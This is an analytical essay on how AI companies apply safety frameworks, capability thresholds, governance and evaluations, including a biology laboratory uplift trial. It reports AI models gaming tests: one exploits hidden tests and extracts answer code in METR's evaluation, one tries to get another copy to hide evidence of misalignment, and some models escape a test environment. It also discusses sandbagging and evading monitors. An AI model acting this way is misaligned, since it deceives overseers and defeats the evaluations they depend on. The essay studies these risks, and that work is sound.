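Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model from August 2026, set off an alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Google decided that it was below the critical capability level, Google's term for a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card (a short public document that accompanies a release), explains why. Google had asked experts to try to get harmful help from the model in two scenarios. The model set off the alert because some of the experts obtained accurate and actionable information throughout both scenarios, and because it gave a modest advantage over what people could find on the web. Google placed it below the critical level because the experts' average scores were modest and they had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

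The need for expert steering is a fairly good reason, because Google's threshold is about attackers with low to medium resources, and a less skilled attacker would get less help than the experts did. The average result is a weaker reason. If a few experts got everything they needed, the information is in the model, and an attacker who learned their method could get it too, regardless of how the other experts did. Somebody at Google had to decide how much weight to give the best results relative to the average, and readers can't repeat that judgement because the card gives no scores for the exercise.

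Google also assessed the model against a separate "tracked" level for the same kinds of weapon, and said the model lacks the "actionable depth" to complete priority routes to harm. That is hard to reconcile with the successful experts' results, though the two assessments may refer to different scenarios.

Google has also used averages in its tests of AI research. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, on a scale that Google had adjusted to human performance. In one task it cut the running time of a script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind judged the model by its average across all the tasks, which was below the alert threshold. Using an average is easier to defend here than in tests of whether a model could help an attacker, because a system that automated research would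 need many skills, while an attacker needs only one method that works.

Gemini 3.7 Flash also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and the card gives no reasons for judging it below the critical level there. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold before February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from May and July, describe extra cyber tests that the company ran because earlier models in the series had reached the alert. Both models were below the critical level. The alert still led to extra testing, but it no longer distinguished one model from the next, and Google's decisions depended on the tests that followed.

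In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) concluded that the model was unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level, because Google had found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The safety buffer supports that inference only if the earlier model was below the alert threshold, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was above it in two domains. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on how accurately Google measured the difference between the two models, and the model card gives no figures for that accuracy either.

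By October Google was less confident. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the summary of Google's safety report on that model, where the company says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" (that is, the model without safeguards) the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. That wording would fit either evidence that points towards danger or tests that are no longer good enough to provide evidence against it. The full report might show which it was, though thezvi complains that it often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean.

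### One model with three scores

Scoring choices can matter more than where the cut-off is set. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR estimates it by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

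GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and METR caught it doing so more often than any other public model that it had run in the same test software. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests for that task. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

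| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer, the lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

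None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every shortcut as a failure probably makes the model look weaker than it is. Counting shortcuts as successes has the opposite fault, because finding the answer to a week's programming is not the same as doing the programming, though it is closer to the ability that a cybersecurity test looks for. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a framework had set a hypothetical cut-off of 40 hours, whether the model was above or below it would have depended on how shortcuts were counted.

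METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and says 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. It also thinks the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. In the terms of the worked example, METR had learned very little from the test, so it relied largely on what it would have believed without it. This was probably sensible, but a long-term trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and catching sudden jumps is one of the main reasons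 to test.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

Cheating can make a score too high. Weak elicitation makes it too low, which mainly reduces the reliability of low scores, the results companies rely on most. Suppose that testers use poor prompts and few tools, so the invented test flags only 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. A flagged model still has about a 21% chance of being dangerous, but the chance for a model with a low score rises from 0.9% to 4.5%.

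A safety margin can absorb some of the error from weak elicitation. An Anthropic employee gave roughly this defence of the company's 2024 tests, which had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The employee said that elicitation had been significantly too weak, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. This defence holds only while the distance is large. Better prompts and tools can raise a model's score just as extra training can, so a gap in elicitation uses up the same margin as growth between tests. If only a factor of 1.5 is left, a modest gap could use it up.

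Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.7 Flash to be below its alert threshold for harmful manipulation, but it too accepts that testing environments may bring out less than the model can do, and gives this as a reason to keep developing safeguards.

Better prompts may not be enough if a model can detect that it is being tested. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly recognised a testing environment but could not get around its restrictions. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. thezvi reports that this awareness is much higher still in Gemini 4 Argon, and finds mixed evidence on how much it affects the results.

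A model can recognise that it is being tested and still try its best, as most students do in an exam. The concern is that it might do badly on purpose, and Google DeepMind's assessment of Argon's weapons-related abilities includes a section on deliberate underperformance. If a model did this successfully, the company would take its low score as grounds for ruling out the danger. A high score is harder to fake, at least without cheating.

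Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it is holding back. OpenAI gave METR access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also approved of OpenAI's practice of not training its models against what they write there, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

METR found the model's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring because they were easy to see. OpenAI had also detected and reported incidents itself, including one that involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. Together, these facts suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR does not think that tests before release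 can show whether a model has improved or has merely become better at evading monitoring. It says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

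## How evidence becomes a decision, and who decides

A company has to decide whether to release a model even when its tests are inconclusive. Under any framework, people have to judge whether the model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, whether the safeguards are strong enough. Good safeguards may make it safe to release a model far above a threshold, while a model barely above it may be unsafe because users can easily talk it out of refusing.

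The two judgements also need different tests. OpenAI removes nearly all of a model's refusals before testing its capabilities, but to find out whether the refusals work, testers have to leave them in.

### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025), staff put a model's test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper testing.

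If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, the risk that remains, and any weaknesses in the information. The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose stronger protections or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

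To recommend release, the group must be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't say how confident. Some people would call themselves confident if they thought the safeguards had a 95% chance of holding, while others would want better odds because severe harm can mean thousands of deaths. OpenAI also doesn't say how much weight to give each kind of evidence, so the group has to decide what to do when a laboratory study and an automated test give conflicting results.

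The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the last word when the group can't agree. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could therefore reject it, act before receiving it, or choose different members the following year.

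The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. It can demand reports, review decisions and reverse them. But OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval before a release, so the committee can prevent a bad release only if it learns of the problem in time.

Making one person answerable for the decision has some merit, and a committee that could block a release simply by not meeting would be a poor safeguard. So it matters more whether anyone finds out when leadership rejects the group's advice. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn of a disagreement.

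### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group depends on the people who prepare its evidence. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave that work to a Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

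OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the outlet that published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The outlet added the denial to the article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

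According to Constantin, nobody disputes that OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two accounts disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

The name probably matters less than whether someone still looks at all the risks together. Constantin argues that no single team now does. A shared manager partly solves this, but combining the findings is only one of that manager's jobs. OpenAI's own framework gives a reason to worry, warning that a model with strong hacking skills that can also act for long periods without direction might get past the monitoring OpenAI uses to track every other risk. Specialists who each study one area could miss that combination. The Safety Advisory Group could still spot it, but only if the reports it receives contain the right evidence.

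Version 2 of the framework refers only to "our team" and contains no commitment to keep a separate team, so whatever happened in July did not violate it.

### Anthropic: from a report on each model to a report on total risk

From October 2024 to February 2026, under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a Capability Report on each model that needed a full assessment, arguing that the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the argument succeeded. If they wanted to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need approval from either.

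Anthropic created the Trust as an independent body to balance the public's interests against those of the company's stockholders, and designed it so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Under a 2023 plan, the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Its influence over a release therefore came mainly through its choice of directors.

In version 2.2, Anthropic allowed itself to go ahead with a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds for the existing protections to be appropriate. It could also go ahead with a model that had crossed a threshold, provided that it had put the stronger protections in place and tested whether the model needed even stronger ones. Staff documented the protections in a Safeguards Report, which went to the same two people. Anthropic promised that if it needed stronger protections and couldn't provide them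 immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", but it did not define those levels.

OpenAI acknowledges that its pair of reports parallels Anthropic's. The main difference was that Anthropic's officer decided jointly with the chief executive and so could block a decision, whereas OpenAI's committee advises the chief executive. The officer also interpreted the policy and received anonymous reports from staff who suspected a breach. The formal role of Anthropic's board was to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

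Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, is built around the Risk Report instead. In a Capability Report, Anthropic assessed whether one model was below a threshold. Anthropic says Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". To do that, it has to combine its judgements of what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. This is closer to what the public wants to know, but it makes failure harder to recognise. When a Capability Report failed to convince the two people who decided, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections, whereas an estimate of total risk leads to action only if someone also decides how much risk is too much.

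A new model can also come out between two reports. In version 3.3, Anthropic refined how it updates its assessment of individual models outside the regular schedule. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has separate sections on the procedures for Risk Reports, what Anthropic may redact from them, and external review. Williams and Freund think the reports are valuable for transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

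Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, gave the Trust some power over this. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Approving reviewers may be the most useful power, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose sympathetic ones. But none of the new powers allows the Trust to stop a release.

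Management can still be stricter than the policy requires. In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. Since February 2026, employees have also had more ways to raise concerns, including an informal route for asking whether something might be a violation. The informal route could catch problems earlier, since people who are unsure of the rule are often reluctant to make a formal accusation.

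### Google: detailed criteria and an unnamed decider

Under version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google first assesses a model's inherent risk, meaning the risk it would pose without safeguards. It then applies safeguards, assesses the risk that remains (the residual risk) and decides whether to accept it. The same version introduced tracked capability levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. Google applies the process to these levels "proportionately".

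If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, Google considers its risk acceptable. If the model has reached a level for misuse, Google can release it only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before. If the model has reached a level for AI research, Google must also judge the risk acceptable before using the model internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research, and it considers how the model tends to behave.

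Google uses a separate criterion for security. It recommends a level of protection for a model's weights at each critical level, but it can accept less if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same level. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google gives no weights for any of these considerations, and some have little to do with its own safeguards. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak protections, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. OpenAI has a similar exception, but with conditions that Google's framework doesn't include. Before relaxing its safeguards because of a rival, OpenAI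 must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Past misuse is also a weak guide to the risks of a new capability, because nobody could have misused the capability before it existed. OpenAI notes that some risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

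Google leaves the decision to accept the risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. In version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve the response to an alert. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Version 3.0 dropped the names. Version 3.1 has a short governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name any bodies.

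Other documents name some of the bodies involved. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on an AGI Futures Council that advises on longer-term questions. In an article on its approach to AGI, Google DeepMind (2025) says its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. The Launch Review forum may well be the unnamed "governance function", or part of it, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether another body can overrule the forum.

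Google has made the wording of its criteria stricter in some places and weaker in others. In version 3.0, Google said it would accept the risk of a model over a threshold "if, for example," certain conditions held. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the conditions now read more like requirements. However, neither version repeats the statement in version 2.0 that Google might put deployment or further development on hold until it had adequate safeguards. Both still say that the process should prevent the release of models with unacceptable risk, although version 3.1 no longer says "reliably". Google may also skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable.

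The table compares the three procedures. It uses Anthropic's version 2.2 because that version had a separate decision for each model.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule them | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Nobody named; the board and the Trust see the decision first | Nobody named |
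| Standard for capability | "Holistic judgment" of all the evidence | "Sufficiently far away" from the thresholds | Assessment indicates that the model has reached no level |
| Standard for safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | Required safeguards in place | Residual risk "acceptable" |
| Main written record | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability Report and Safeguards Report | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels |

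None of the companies expresses its standard as a probability, so two people could agree that a model had a 5% chance of being over a threshold and still disagree about whether it met the standard.

### Precautionary designation

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether a model is above or below a capability threshold. A company makes a precautionary designation when it treats the model as above the threshold because it cannot show that the model is below. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic would do this if staff could not make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections on this basis in May 2025, and later concluded that the standard had proved feasible to implement.

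Precautionary designation shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to release a model without safeguards. They have to show that the model isn't dangerous, whereas ordinarily someone who wants safeguards has to show that it is. This shift can change the decision even when the evidence is the same. In the worked example with invented numbers, a flagged model had a 21% chance of being dangerous. The company could release this model without safeguards if it required them only when danger was more likely than not, but not if it required them unless the chance of danger was below 1%.

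The rule matters most when a test saturates, because a company that waits for proof of danger will then never add safeguards, while one that requires proof of safety always will. Precautionary designation therefore makes a company add safeguards when its own tests are weak, which gives it a reason to improve the tests. This incentive is weaker when the safeguards are less burdensome. Once a company has filters running at little cost, it may see no reason to run an expensive laboratory trial to find out whether it needs them.

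Flagging safe models also burdens users. In the example, 79% of flagged models are safe, and each would refuse some legitimate questions from biologists or security researchers for no benefit. Outsiders also learn less from a precautionary designation than from a finding that the model is dangerous, and the two are easy to confuse.

Companies give up much more by taking precautions at the highest thresholds. At OpenAI's High level, a precautionary designation means adding safeguards that the company knows how to build. At the Critical level, where OpenAI's guideline is to halt development, it could mean stopping work on a model that may turn out to be harmless. Companies will probably be more reluctant to make a precautionary designation at this level, even though mistakes there would be worse.

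OpenAI's framework has no general rule for cases where it remains undecided whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the framework, staff should begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross one, without waiting for a decision. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI suggests, among other responses, assuming a cautious upper limit for its real ability.

Google has made uncertainty part of a threshold's definition. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (the ability to get round basic oversight and to understand its own circumstances) when, without further protections, Google "cannot rule out" that these abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. This rule is precautionary because Google doesn't have to show that the model would do so. Google is less clear about doubtful cases for its other levels. A model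 is acceptable if the assessment indicates that it has reached no level, and needs further protections if the assessment indicates that it has reached one. In October, Google said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching two critical levels, which doesn't clearly fit either case.

A company can also take precautions without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. If the model had crossed the AI research threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The sabotage report includes much of the same material. Producing it was sensible given the uncertainty about whether the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic did so under a separate promise, not under the rule for models that had crossed it.

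### Judging whether the safeguards are enough

Once a company decides that a model is over a threshold, or might be, it has to judge the safeguards, with even fewer numbers to rely on. A capability test measures what a model can do now, but judging safeguards requires predicting what attackers will try after the release, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

OpenAI once hoped to test its safeguards by rerunning its capability evaluations with the safeguards switched on and seeing whether the scores fell. In version 2, it calls this approach flawed and replaces it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. A model that refuses every question on a biology exam scores zero, but that score doesn't show whether the model would still refuse if an attacker rephrased the question and tried again.

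OpenAI now expects the Safeguards Report to support one or more claims about each plausible, known route to severe harm. For human attackers, the three possible claims are that the model resists attempts to get dangerous help, that monitoring catches attackers before they do too much harm, and that the company gives access only to people it has reason to trust. To test these claims, OpenAI can measure how much effort skilled testers need to break through, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals), or how many accounts testers can open without detection. OpenAI publishes no pass marks for these numbers.

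If the danger comes from the model itself, the company needs other claims. It might argue that the model can't carry out the harm alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions would stop it, that people or other AI systems would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need. Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. OpenAI suggests testing whether a model can break simplified versions of the security controls, since a model that can't is unlikely to break the real ones. Claims about a model's values are harder to support, because they have to hold in situations unlike any in the tests.

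Estimating how well several layers of protection work together takes still more judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 95%, so 50 get past it. A monitor catches 90% of harmful requests when tested separately. If it is just as good at catching the 50 that got past the model, five get through. But if wording that gets past the model also gets past the monitor half the time, 25 get through, even though each layer's success rate when tested separately is the same.

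Companies deal with such questions in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where regulators can't wait for accident statistics before judging whether a system is safe. Google defines a safety case as an "assessable argument" that safeguards have reduced the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. In the example of the two layers, a reviewer could see that the figure of five requests depends on an assumption about the monitor, and ask for that assumption to be tested.

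In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind explained how a safety case might work for a model that tried to undermine human control. A company could claim that the model lacked the ability to do so. If that was no longer true, the company could claim that an automated monitor would catch the model, and test this in a "control evaluation", which checks whether the protections would hold against a hostile model. Once a monitor could no longer pass, the model would be at a higher critical level, for which Google was still looking for protections. This gave the safety case a definite point of failure, although Google set no passing score for the control evaluation.

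In version 3.0, Google made a safety case the main form of assessment for any model over a critical level for misuse or AI research. In version 3.1, the safety case supplements a residual risk assessment, and models that have reached only a tracked level need only the residual risk assessment. In both versions, the governance function has to approve the safety case before an external release.

A safety case can still be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, because reviewers can check the evidence for each claim, but the document won't mention attacks its writers never considered. Both companies therefore plan to revisit their conclusions after release. Google may update a safety case when monitoring or an incident turns up new information, and OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Neither says how many successful attacks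 would show that the original judgement was wrong.

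## Biology: models that pass the tests while the danger stays uncertain

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required them. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

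Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the protections, but the company began preparing them because it thought the next models were increasingly likely to meet the threshold, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic later described the decision as a precaution that followed from improving test results. The measures on the product itself targeted a narrow set of weapons-related tasks, so most users would never notice them.

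In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, despite having no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

By then the companies roughly agreed on what they were looking for. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong, compared six members' thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It found that, with slight variations, they all depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. But the members had not agreed on how much help counts as "significant". The Forum also thought that no single test was likely to settle whether a model gives that much help, and that it was still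 unclear which combination of evidence would.

### The tests and their cut-offs

Anthropic publishes a document called a system card with each major model. The *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes about ten kinds of test that Anthropic ran on the model. Some were sets of biology questions. In others, the model worked through a long task by itself, experts tried to get harmful help from it, or people attempted a planning exercise with and without it. Even with all these results, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give a would-be attacker significant help.

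Three of the automated tests were still in use a year later. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, gives the scores above which the company considers a result notable. The table shows two of the three tests and includes Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, for comparison.

| Test | Notable score | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task, first version | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
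| Long virology task, second version | Above 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.470 | 0.574 |

The third test measures whether a model can get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic's lower level of concern starts when a model manages this for all ten pathogens in the test. Opus 4.8 managed it for seven.

Opus 4.8 fell below the cut-off on some tests and passed it on others, and its results differed even between the two versions of the same kind of task. Anthropic didn't need to resolve this, because it already applied the stricter protections to the model. It says that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is a sensible use of experts' time, but it means the public may never get a firm answer.

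On the questions with images, both models in the table scored more than twice the experts' average. Neither is close to full marks, so the test can still rank them, but its cut-off no longer separates them.

Experts also wrote these questions in their own vocabulary, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

### Between low risk and high risk

When Anthropic announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* in February 2026, it wrote that biology was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. But those results weren't enough for a strong argument that the risk was high, either. One would expect this pattern from tests that are better at ruling a danger out than at ruling it in.

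The ambiguity did little to weaken Anthropic's own safeguards, because the company could add them as a precaution. It did more to undermine a second purpose of the policy. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, the company could show its evidence to governments and other companies and persuade them to act too. "We can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for action. A company can reasonably restrict itself because of a doubt, but it is much harder to ask a competitor or a legislature to act for the same reason.

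Anthropic had looked for better evidence, and supported a large laboratory trial. It found the results ambiguous as well.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

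For eight weeks from late June 2025, participants worked alone in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Their five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus used as a laboratory research tool, and measuring RNA. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave participants a goal for each task but no method, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

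The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the organisers assigned the groups.

The preregistered main outcome in Hong and colleagues' study was completing all three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. This difference means almost nothing, because one more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

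The trial had too few successes because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success (from about 6.6% to about 12% of participants).

Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, and the gap was widest for growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.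 The AI models seem to have helped people get started and get further, even when those people did not finish.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered outcome. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part, since it makes a very large effect from these models unlikely.

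It is unclear whether an effect of 1.4 would be "significant" help. For completing all three middle tasks, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in 1,000 beginners can complete them with the internet alone, as in the trial, then about 87 could with AI, with a range from 45 to 155. The companies don't specify in their definitions whether 21 extra people in 1,000 would be enough, so a larger trial with a precise answer might still have left the determination open.

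### Why the result does not carry over to later models

The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 by then. It said such studies had not resolved its uncertainty partly because more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The delay matters more for a weak effect than for a strong one. If the trial had found that AI tripled the success rate, people could safely have assumed that later models would help at least as much. A finding of little or no help applies only until models get better at helping with whatever held people back.

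The models were part of what held people back. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it got the materials right no more often. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, and users may improve too. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though pictures could have shown the model what was going wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with models connected to better tools.

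Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. So beginners could not make full use of the information the models could provide, and models with higher exam scores won't necessarily change that.

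The trial also didn't require participants to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. These omissions made the work easier for both groups, but nobody knows whether AI would have helped more or less with the missing parts.

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials to deal with the low success rates. Either would make the next result more precise, but it would arrive later, so the models it describes would be even further out of date.

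### A new wording for novel weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns beginners who gain some of the abilities of experts. Its second, higher threshold is for weapons that do not yet exist, and concerns experts who gain abilities that hardly anyone has. This is harder to test because there are so few people to compare the model with.

Anthropic changed the definition in version 3.3 of its policy, dated 26 May 2026. The table compares the new definition with the one in version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026.

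| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps them to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replaces a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, so that it can do the whole job |
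| How bad the harm could be | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What the comparison is | None in the definition | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

In a footnote, Anthropic suggests the "small number" of such specialists might be in the hundreds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the new definition.

Anthropic wrote in its record of policy versions that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the Opus 4.8 system card, it called the change a clarification of what it had meant all along. It added that its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also hold for the new one.

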